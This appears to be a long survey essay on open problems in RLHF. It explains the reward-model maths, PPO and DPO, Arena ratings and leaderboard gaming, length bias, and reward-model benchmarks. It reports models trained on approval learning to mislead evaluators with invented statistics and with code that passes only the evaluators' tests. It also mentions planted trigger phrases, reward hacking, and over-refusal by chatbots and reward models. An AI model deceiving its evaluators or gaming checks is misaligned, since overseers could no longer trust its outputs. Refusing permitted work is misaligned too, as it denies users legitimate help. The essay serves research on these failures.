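# Open research questions in reinforcement learning from human feedback

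## What is RLHF, and which of its problems are still open?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a machine learning system, now usually a large language model, on people's judgements of its output. People compare the model's responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher on the reward model. The method exists because some goals are hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a good poem, but most people can say which of two poems they prefer, and choosing is much less work than writing one.

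*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the standard form of RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The method has an older root in revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can infer what people want from what they choose. RLHF first succeeded on control problems, then on summarising and instruction-following, and became famous with the release of ChatGPT. By 2023, models trained this way already had many known problems, including inventing facts, leaking private information and giving in to users who tried to make them break their rules.

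### One prompt through the pipeline

Training starts from a model pretrained on web text, which continues text more readily than it answers questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes the usual remedy, instruction tuning, in which developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe most later work copied, used about 10,000 examples for this step, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

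In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert gave two commercial models the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish" and asked his audience which poem was better. Paid labellers make the same kind of comparison, except that both responses normally come from the model in training or a closely related one. Labellers may also rate how much better one response is (Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale), but developers usually discard the strength of the preference. They keep a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the labeller preferred that response to the other, and both may be bad.

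The reward model is itself a language model, often a copy of the instruction-tuned one, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number, the score r. To get from scores to choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a test suite for reward models, give it in its usual form. For two responses A and B to the same prompt:

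P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), so only the gap between the scores matters. If poem A scores one point above poem B, the model predicts people will prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%, and no gap gives 50%. Adding a hundred points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a reward model's score for a single response means little on its own.

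Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the labellers' actual choices come out as probable as possible. For each preference pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

With the chosen poem one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. At a tie it is 0.69, and with the chosen poem one point behind it is 1.31. The slope of this curve equals the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice, so pairs in the wrong order move the parameters most and pairs with a wide, correct margin hardly move them at all. A labeller's slip therefore pulls hard, since the algorithm cannot tell it from a bad mistake by the reward model. (Whether human choices fit the formula in the first place is a separate worry.)

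### Training the policy

The third stage changes the language model itself, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy: a rule that gives each possible response a probability. In most reinforcement learning an agent takes many steps and collects rewards along the way. Here the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the whole poem counts as one action, and one score arrives at the end. The objective is

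maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y a response from the current policy π, and π_ref the policy before this stage began. The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy has moved. For each response one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and the average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. A poem that has become ten times as likely contributes about 2.3, times the weight β. Casper and colleagues report that without such a penalty, language models in reinforcement learning often end up writing nonsense that happens to score well.

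The exact solution of this objective shows how much β matters. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the two goldfish poems are the only possible responses, equally likely at the start, and one point apart in score. With β = 1, the trained policy writes the better-scored poem 73% of the time, the same rate at which people supposedly prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so optimising the objective correctly turns a mild majority preference into near-certainty.

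Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic way to approximate that solution. The current policy generates a batch of responses, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. PPO then makes the words in a response more probable if it scored better than expected, and less probable if it scored worse. PPO also clips each update to limit how much any one batch can change the policy. The cycle then repeats with fresh responses.

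Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without generating any new text, which makes it far simpler to run. The formula that gives the ideal policy from the scores can be inverted to give the scores implied by any policy. A response's implied score is β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a constant that cancels because it is the same for both responses in a pair. DPO uses these scores in the Bradley-Terry loss to train the policy.

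Best-of-N does not change the policy's parameters. The policy generates N poems, say sixteen, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The extra computation is repeated for every request, but a researcher who wants to test how useful a reward model is needs much less compute for this than for a training run.

Which of these methods works best is not fully settled. Malik and colleagues mention reports that simpler methods like DPO do better in many cases. Lambert, a co-author of that paper, argues in his textbook that reinforcement learning continues to outperform them, however, though he concedes that its advantage is hard to quantify. All of these methods use a score or labels as a proxy for quality, and enough optimisation can improve the proxy while lowering quality.

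### Two lists of open problems

Casper and colleagues reviewed each stage of the RLHF pipeline and listed 23 problems. They classed 13 as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could solve them, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that they would need either a method other than RLHF or another safeguard to compensate for them.

Ten of the 23 problems concern the human feedback. Labellers get tired, and those paid per item have reason to hurry. A malicious labeller could plant a phrase that triggers bad behaviour in the model. Some labellers cannot see enough to judge correctly. In one experiment, people watched two-dimensional images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and the hand learned to look successful by moving between the viewer and the object. Casper and colleagues think all of these problems can be fixed, at some expense, but not the problem of tasks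 that are too hard for people to judge. They cite a study in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They also see no way within RLHF to stop people from being misled, since a model trained on approval benefits from confident mistakes that nobody catches.

The reward model has the highest proportion of fundamental problems, at four out of five. One person's values are hard to represent in a single function, and a whole society's are harder. Even correct labels allow many different reward models, some of which generalise wrongly, and a policy optimised hard enough tends to exploit any imperfect score. For the policy, the survey classes unstable reinforcement learning, vulnerability to attack, biases inherited from pretraining, and the loss of variety in responses as tractable. It classes the pursuit of wrong goals in unfamiliar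 situations and a tendency to seek power as fundamental. The last two problems, both labelled tractable, come from training two models that depend on each other, because the reward model is least accurate on the kinds of responses the policy is moving towards.

The labels should be treated with some caution, and Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft. "Tractable" is best read here as "no known argument rules out a fix". They classify the fifth reward model problem, that reward models are difficult and expensive to evaluate, as tractable because one can perform "thorough and expensive evaluations", which nearly restates the problem. They also classify resistance to attack as tractable, although they acknowledge in the same appendix that certified robustness against realistic attacks has been out of reach in practice. They describe the failure of a single reward function to represent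 a diverse society as a limit of AI alignment in general, so leaving RLHF would not remove it.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, came at the matter from intellectual history. RLHF borrows its optimisation machinery from control theory, where a reward has a clear meaning (use less energy, keep the pole upright), and applies it to preferences, which drift and depend on context. They pick out four assumptions that the older fields state openly and six presumptions that practitioners make without saying so. One of the latter is that the only preferences in a reward model are those in its training data. From these come eight groups of questions: two about the model, three about data and three about optimisation. Their main complaint is that developers rarely release reward models or examine them, and judge them only by whether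 the finished product seems good. (The paper prints the reward model's loss with the two scores swapped. Anyone who minimised it as printed would train a model to favour the rejected responses.)

The two lists cut the subject up differently, but most of their entries fall under four headings.

| | Casper and colleagues | Lambert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Human approval both trains the reward model and tests it, so the errors coincide | Does the reward peak at the same point in training as accuracy on evaluations? |
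| Preference modelling | One function cannot hold one person's values, let alone everyone's | Do pairwise choices capture preferences? Is disagreement noise or information? |
| Interpretability | A reward model can fit its data through unexpected features | Which biases of the underlying language model carry over into the reward model? |
| System-wide effects | Less variety, worse calibration, flattery, openness to attack | Do the changes in the model match what the written instructions to labellers intended? |

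Interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model computes by looking inside it, has the least support of the four headings. It is not among the 23 problems, and Casper and colleagues introduce it only afterwards, as a complement to RLHF that was itself unsolved. Lambert and colleagues make a more concrete suggestion. Because a reward model is a language model with an extra output, one can often still make it generate text and see what the training has changed. The other three headings nevertheless depend on interpretability. If nobody knows which features of a poem determined its score, a good test result doesn't show whether the reward model will work on the next kind of prompt, and odd behavior in the finished policy is hard to trace to a cause.

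### RLHF beside its rivals in 2026

In early 2023 RLHF was nearly synonymous with post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a product, but it is now one component of that work. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. A program can compute these rewards, for example by checking whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. DeepSeek R1 relied mainly on such rewards and used preference reward models alongside them only in a final stage. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of what pretraining had taken, and that share has been growing across the field since.

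The recipes of 2026 split the work up further. In Lambert's account, several developers now train a separate specialist for each domain, with further instruction tuning and extensive reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to imitate the specialists on responses it generates itself. Kimi K3 has nine such specialists, while DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra have more than ten each. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before that imitation step. Developers of the most complex models publish only part of their process, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the training still relies on human comparisons.

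Verifiable rewards remove the need for a reward model wherever responses can be checked automatically. If a prompt asks for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a few lines of code can check the first letters. But there is no similar check for whether the poem is good, or for much of what people ask of chatbots.

AI feedback keeps the RLHF pipeline but replaces the human labeller with a language model. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that this became the default after some early debate. Price helps explain why, since he estimates that a human comparison costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. He repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but carry systematic errors. More data averages out noise but doesn't remove bias, such as the tendency of language models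 used as judges to favour their own writing. The first papers claimed that AI feedback could replace people entirely. Later ones found that the best mixture sends most comparisons to AI and the hard ones to people, but nobody has worked out the right balance across domains.

Developers can also write down what the judge should look for. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a language model criticises responses and chooses between them using a list of general principles. A rubric is similar, but its criteria are written for a single prompt. For the goldfish poem, they might be that the poem is short, that the goldfish is an optimist and that its optimism lasts to the final line. Unlike a reward model's score, a rubric shows people the criteria, so they can debate them. Someone still has to choose those criteria, and a model still has to judge whether a response meets them.

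So the substitutes reduce cost and fatigue, and in mathematics and code they avoid much of the problem of modelling preferences. In other areas, they mostly shift that problem to whatever supplies the feedback. Casper and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AI that supplies feedback must itself be aligned, and that if it is trained on feedback from another AI, that AI must be aligned too. In three experiments they cite, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time.

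### Why human preference data is scarce

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. This is partly because the data is expensive. A modest contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and buyers often discard much of the first batches while both sides work out what the instructions mean. Vendors' standard terms also often forbid buyers from publishing the data.

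The data is also less useful for training other models, because each family of models has its own tendencies and makes its own mistakes. Comparisons help most when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A public set of comparisons between other models' poems is therefore less useful to a new project than its size suggests, and many newcomers skip human data and use AI labels or somebody else's reward model. The leading laboratories treat their human data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well. Either the laboratories can measure a benefit that those studies miss, or their advantage comes from something else, perhaps the prompts or signals from millions of users. Lambert slightly prefers the second explanation, but the evidence needed to settle the question is private.

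This seriously hinders work on the two lists. Lambert and colleagues asked in 2023 whether labellers follow their instructions or their own taste, whether their preferences shift over a day of judging, and how much the interface sways them. Outsiders can hardly begin to answer these questions without both the data and the instructions. In the same year, Casper and colleagues asked companies to disclose how they select and train evaluators, choose the examples, and handle disagreement in the reward model's loss, as well as what their tests of the reward model found. They suggested private disclosure to auditors where publication would reveal too much.

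## How can we tell whether RLHF has made a model better?

Outsiders seldom see the preference data used to train a model, but they can test the finished model. They can ask people to compare its responses with another model's and report a win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. They can replace those people with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade responses. They can also look up the model's rating on a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models, or test it on questions with known answers. Win rates, votes and LLM judges all measure approval, which is also what RLHF trains for, so a model can score higher on all of them without becoming more accurate.

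### Human win rates: InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to label InstructGPT's training data and later judge the finished models. The contractors judged the models on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. The standard baseline was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after instruction tuning but before any reinforcement learning.

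Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But plain GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so the 85% reflects the combined effect of instruction tuning and RLHF. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the instruction-tuned baseline 73% of the time, which is a better estimate of what the preference data and reinforcement learning added.

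Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, because the original prompts had been written for earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. New labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers, so it is unlikely that the model had merely learned the tastes of 40 individuals. However, the new labellers came from the same vendors, and they too had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer had wanted. The original labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

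Results on tests with known answers were more mixed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On two reading comprehension tests, a sentence completion test and French-to-English translation, reinforcement learning at first made the model worse than GPT-3, and the team had to mix ordinary pretraining text back into training to reverse most of the decline. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a model a hundred times its size, but the win rates did not show that it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size.

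Tests with known answers can mislead too, mainly because they leave out most of what people use the models for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of OpenAI customers' use of its models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

A model's win rate also depends on which model it is compared with. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 said that the pumpkin would attract the ball because it is a strong magnet. InstructGPT said that nobody could predict the outcome accurately, and listed factors and possibilities. Most people would prefer InstructGPT's answer, although it is a poor one, since the cannonball would destroy the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged because they had asked labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

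### Arena ratings

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now simply Arena, opened this kind of comparison to the public in 2023. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor writes a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes and found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters. By 2026, according to Lambert, the company behind the site was earning an annualised $100 million or so, within eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses.

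The ratings look like chess ratings. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena* uses the same logistic curve in powers of ten, which turns a gap between two ratings into an expected win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If A is rated 50 points higher than B, A should win 57% of the time. This rises to 64% at 100 points, 76% at 200 and 91% at 400. The 400 in the Elo formula comes from a chess convention. According to University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the US Chess Federation already used classes of players 200 points wide, and Arpad Elo chose the scale so that a player one class up would win about three games in four.

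This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with one point of reward model score equal to about 174 arena points. The site at first updated its ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games. Arena says it later switched to fitting all the votes at once because it has the complete record of votes and because most models, unlike chess players, don't change over time. It also adds 1,000 to every rating, only to bring the numbers into the range of chess ratings.

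A rating summarises which responses visitors preferred on the prompts they happened to type. A 20-point lead can move a model several places up the table, even though the model wins only 53% of its contests with the one it overtook.

### How much of the gain is length?

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked far higher in Chatbot Arena than people who followed these models expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes this to the model's heavy use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing slightly too many requests.

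*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had already measured how much length, one feature of style, contributes to the gains from RLHF. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). Responses became longer in all three. The researchers then grouped the responses by length into bands of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If PPO had improved the responses without lengthening them, the gain within bands would have matched the overall gain.

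They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length, rising as a response approached a target length and falling beyond it. As a cruder comparison, they drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. Language models simulating human annotators judged every variant against the starting model on 500 prompts.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
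| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The shares in the second row are based on the reward model's score, not on people's opinions. The 2% for WebGPT is also uncertain, because PPO lengthened the responses so much that few length bands contained examples from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%. The win rates are stronger evidence. With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so there is no detectable difference between using a learned reward model and rewarding length alone.

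The simulated annotators' preference for long responses can't fully explain the length-only policy's wins. On WebGPT, that policy won 56% of the time with responses averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight responses won 48% of the time with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty keeps the policy from padding its responses with repetition, so the easiest way to write more is to add description. Some of the improvement may therefore be real, but a win rate above 50% evidently doesn't show that the reward model had learned much about quality.

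The usual correction puts style into the same regression that produces the ratings:

log-odds that A wins = (r_A − r_B) + γ · (style_A − style_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the models' scores, the style term might be the difference in length between their answers, and γ, estimated from all the votes together, measures how strongly voters favour that feature of style. Suppose the longer of two goldfish poems comes from a model that wins 60% of its contests with the other, and the extra length alone would raise a model's win rate from 50% to 57%. Subtracting the log-odds of 57% from the log-odds of 60% gives a win rate of about 53% with the effect of length removed. When LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controlled for length and for markdown, the codes that produce headings, bold type and lists, the arena's ranking changed.

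The control can also remove too much. If a longer answer wins because it contains a step that the shorter one left out, the regression may still attribute the win to length. The control also corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended it to emojis and emotional tone, after noticing that newer models in the arena had become more expressive. A developer who trains against the corrected rating still has a strong incentive to find features that it doesn't correct for.

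### Private testing and selective reporting

Developers can also improve a rating by choosing which result to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million arena contests involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under false names and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 such variants in the arena shortly before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then took second place with the model it made public.

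Entering several models and publishing only the best score is best-of-N applied to a leaderboard. Every rating is partly luck because it rests on a limited number of votes. If a company entered 27 identical copies of one model, the best would on average score about two standard errors above the true value. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, tried this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

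LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, about 20 points either way, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't refute the complaint, because a company exploits this noise by publishing its best score. The size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their summary puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants and their main text at about 50 points for 20. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, worth less than 2 percentage points in win rate, and it expected even this to fade as new votes came in.

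Fresh votes remove the luck, but a company that privately tests 27 variants will still pick the one whose style arena visitors like best. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the site is helping developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well visitors' votes reflect quality in general.

The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had together received under 30%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained models on a fixed budget and raised the share of arena data from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge,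 so the result doesn't prove that the same models would rise in the arena itself. It also denied favouritism, saying its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that every developer could submit variants, and that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired. This matters because the Bradley-Terry model uses results against other models to compare two that were never paired. If too few comparisons connect old and new models, or visitors' prompts change after a model has gone, its rating is no longer comparable with those near it. The operators promised to mark retired models clearly. They also said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, they would label the released model's score provisional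 until it had received 2,000 votes after the release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more: a public limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing any score.

### Language models as judges

LLM judges are cheap enough to use after every training run, and they seem to agree well with people. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and the arena. But that figure measures how similarly the two tests rank a whole field of models, from weak to strong, and averaging over many prompts hides many wrong verdicts. Someone evaluating RLHF usually has to make a harder comparison, between two versions of one model that are close in quality. One version has learned to write longer and more polished responses, and the judge may favour them for their length and polish alone.

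Results published in 2025 suggest that this is a real danger. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment, using a large collection of standardised tests, and found no correlation. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and language models a set of deliberately flawed answers and found a worrying bias in how they rated answers with factual errors. The human raters were part of this problem, so an LLM judge could agree with them and still be wrong.

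Perfect agreement with human labellers is not a sensible goal for an LLM judge. If two InstructGPT labellers chose the same response 73% of the time, a judge that matched a labeller 73% of the time would be about as good as a second labeller. But the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements are noise or bias.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable human approval is, using two tasks where they knew the right answers.

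The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five readers without a time limit had established the right answer. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The policy had to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

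Wen and colleagues instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter models and then trained them with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

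The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience in reading and question answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python well. The team had trained them and dropped candidates who did poorly or were careless. They judged responses to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They had 3 minutes per question, with access to the passage, and 10 minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests.

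| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in correctness | barely any | barely any | barely any |
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False-positive rate before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

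The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the responses had become harder to judge. Arguments for wrong answers had fewer contradictions and cited invented statistics or selected quotations. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one case, a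 program from the trained model passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The program from the model before RLHF had passed 58% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

To find the cause, the researchers repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness then improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less. So reinforcement learning could teach these models the tasks, and they had learned to persuade because the original reward imitated human judgement. A method for detecting deliberately planted bad behaviour from a model's internal activations was almost perfect on the model it was designed for, but hardly better than chance in this study.

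The evaluators might have caught many more errors with an hour each instead of three minutes. Reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed takes about a quarter of an hour, so they couldn't have read a whole passage in the time allowed. Still, Wen and colleagues suggest that a typical crowd voter spends only one minute. They acknowledge that they didn't vary the evaluators' ability and that they studied only two kinds of task. The models were also small by later standards, and the programming reward was designed by hand to imitate human checking.

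The experiment also limits what one can conclude from the arena's agreement with experts. A measure can track quality well across models not optimised for it but stop doing so for a model trained on it. In that case, approval is least reliable as a final test for the models that RLHF produces.

### A fair comparison

A fair test of RLHF would start every method from the same instruction-tuned model and train it on the same preference pairs. InstructGPT's 85% and 73% show how much the starting model matters. The obvious method to compare with PPO is DPO. Since PPO needs far more computation, the experimenter should either give both methods the same total or report what the extra computation improved. That total should include failed attempts. If the experimenter tries 27 settings for one method and only one for the other, the first has an unfair advantage, which is the same problem the leaderboard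 has.

Each method needs several training runs with different random seeds. More test prompts make the estimate for one trained model more precise, but they don't show how much results vary between runs. Many evaluations also have too few prompts to tell a true win rate of 52% from a tie, which takes about 2,400 comparisons. Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward would be a useful additional baseline, because a reward model that can't beat it isn't worth training.

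Finally, the comparison needs a measure that the training did not target. The reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is unsuitable because it is what Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy". In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the researchers trained the policy on the two simplest tests and then checked it on all of them. A poem about a goldfish has no such tests, and a win rate, which is based on one response per prompt, would not reveal that a policy now writes nearly the same poem every time. For factual and technical responses, though, an experimenter can ask experts who took no part in the labelling to check every claim in a sample, with no time limit. If hurried evaluators prefer the new policy but the experts find as many errors as before, the training has mostly made the policy's mistakes harder to see.

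## Can a reward model be tested before it is used for training?

The only sure way to find out whether a reward model works is to train a policy with it and then evaluate the policy. This requires a training run for every candidate, and the finished policies are difficult to evaluate. Testing the reward models directly on a benchmark is much faster. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025) takes about 8 minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters and about 30 minutes on one with 70 billion. But the reward model with the highest score is only worth choosing if it would also train the best policy, or at least a good one.

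### How the benchmarks work

Developers used to test a reward model on preference pairs held back from its training data or taken from older datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, point out that labellers disagree so often on these sets that accuracy does not exceed 60 to 70%. Their benchmark, RewardBench, mostly uses pairs in which one response is better for a reason that anyone can check. For example, one program works and the other has a bug, or one response answers the question and the other answers a similar question instead. The reward model scores each response separately and gets a point if the better one scores higher, so guessing earns 50%. The main set has 2,985 pairs in four sections: easy chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Older preference data also counts towards the final score, at half weight.

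The scores for individual sections were more informative than the total. Starling-RM-34B, one of the best reward models of early 2024, ranked 91% of one set of ordinary chat pairs correctly. When the rejected response was a fluent answer to a related question, it ranked only 31% correctly, well below chance. In the safety section, UltraRM-13b ranked a refusal above a dangerous answer in just 18% of pairs. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did so in 93%, but it also ranked refusals above most of the good answers to harmless questions that contained alarming words. A policy trained with UltraRM-13b would probably answer too many dangerous requests, while one trained with Qwen1.5-14B-Chat would probably refuse too many harmless ones.

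RM-Bench, also from 2024, reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the length and style of the responses. A reward model that has learned to give higher scores to long answers with headings will fail when only the wrong answer has those features.

Most of RewardBench's prompts came from tests that developers also run on finished models, so if a reward model's score correlates with a policy's score on those tests, the overlap may be the reason. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. They also made guessing harder by giving each prompt in five of the six domains one right response and three wrong ones, so a random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

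| Domain | Prompts | What the right response does | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence | A program, then people |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | A majority vote among models' answers, then people |
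| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that a model should decline | A language model with written rules, then people |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | The team checked the method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | People |

In one mathematics item, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and all three wrong responses call it obtuse. The factuality labels are less certain. The team discarded the roughly 30% of candidate items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. That removed many bad labels, but presumably also many of the errors that are hardest to spot.

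The ties domain tests how a reward model scores several equally good answers, which pairs cannot test. For example, a policy asked to name a colour of the rainbow may say red, green or blue, and none of these answers is better than the others. One part of the score tests whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and the other tests whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 2.1, green 1.9, blue 1.6 and brown 0.4. The lowest correct answer is 1.2 points above brown and the correct answers differ by only 0.5, so the reward model passes both tests. If red instead scored 4.0, the order would still be right, but the spread of 2.4 would be twice the gap, and training would push the policy harder towards saying "red" than towards being correct. Even the 0.5-point spread in the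 first example would make "red" about 150 times as likely as "blue" under the formula for the ideal policy with β = 0.1, if the two started out equally likely.

Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. The best in the paper's ranking is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 84.1%. It beats much larger language models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). It scores 98% on focus and 97% on safety but only 66% on precise instructions, and it trails Gemini by 12 points in mathematics. Published scores for newer judges are higher, such as 93.4% for GPT-5, but they come from a version that splits each item into three pairs and leaves out ties. Random guessing scores 50% on that version, so the figures are not comparable.

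Neither RewardBench nor its successor covers everything that people now train policies to do. RewardBench's only multi-turn conversations are in the half-weighted section of older data. Malik and colleagues list separate benchmarks for web agents, search-based answers, images, other languages and the individual steps of a proof.

### Nine reward models and the policies they trained

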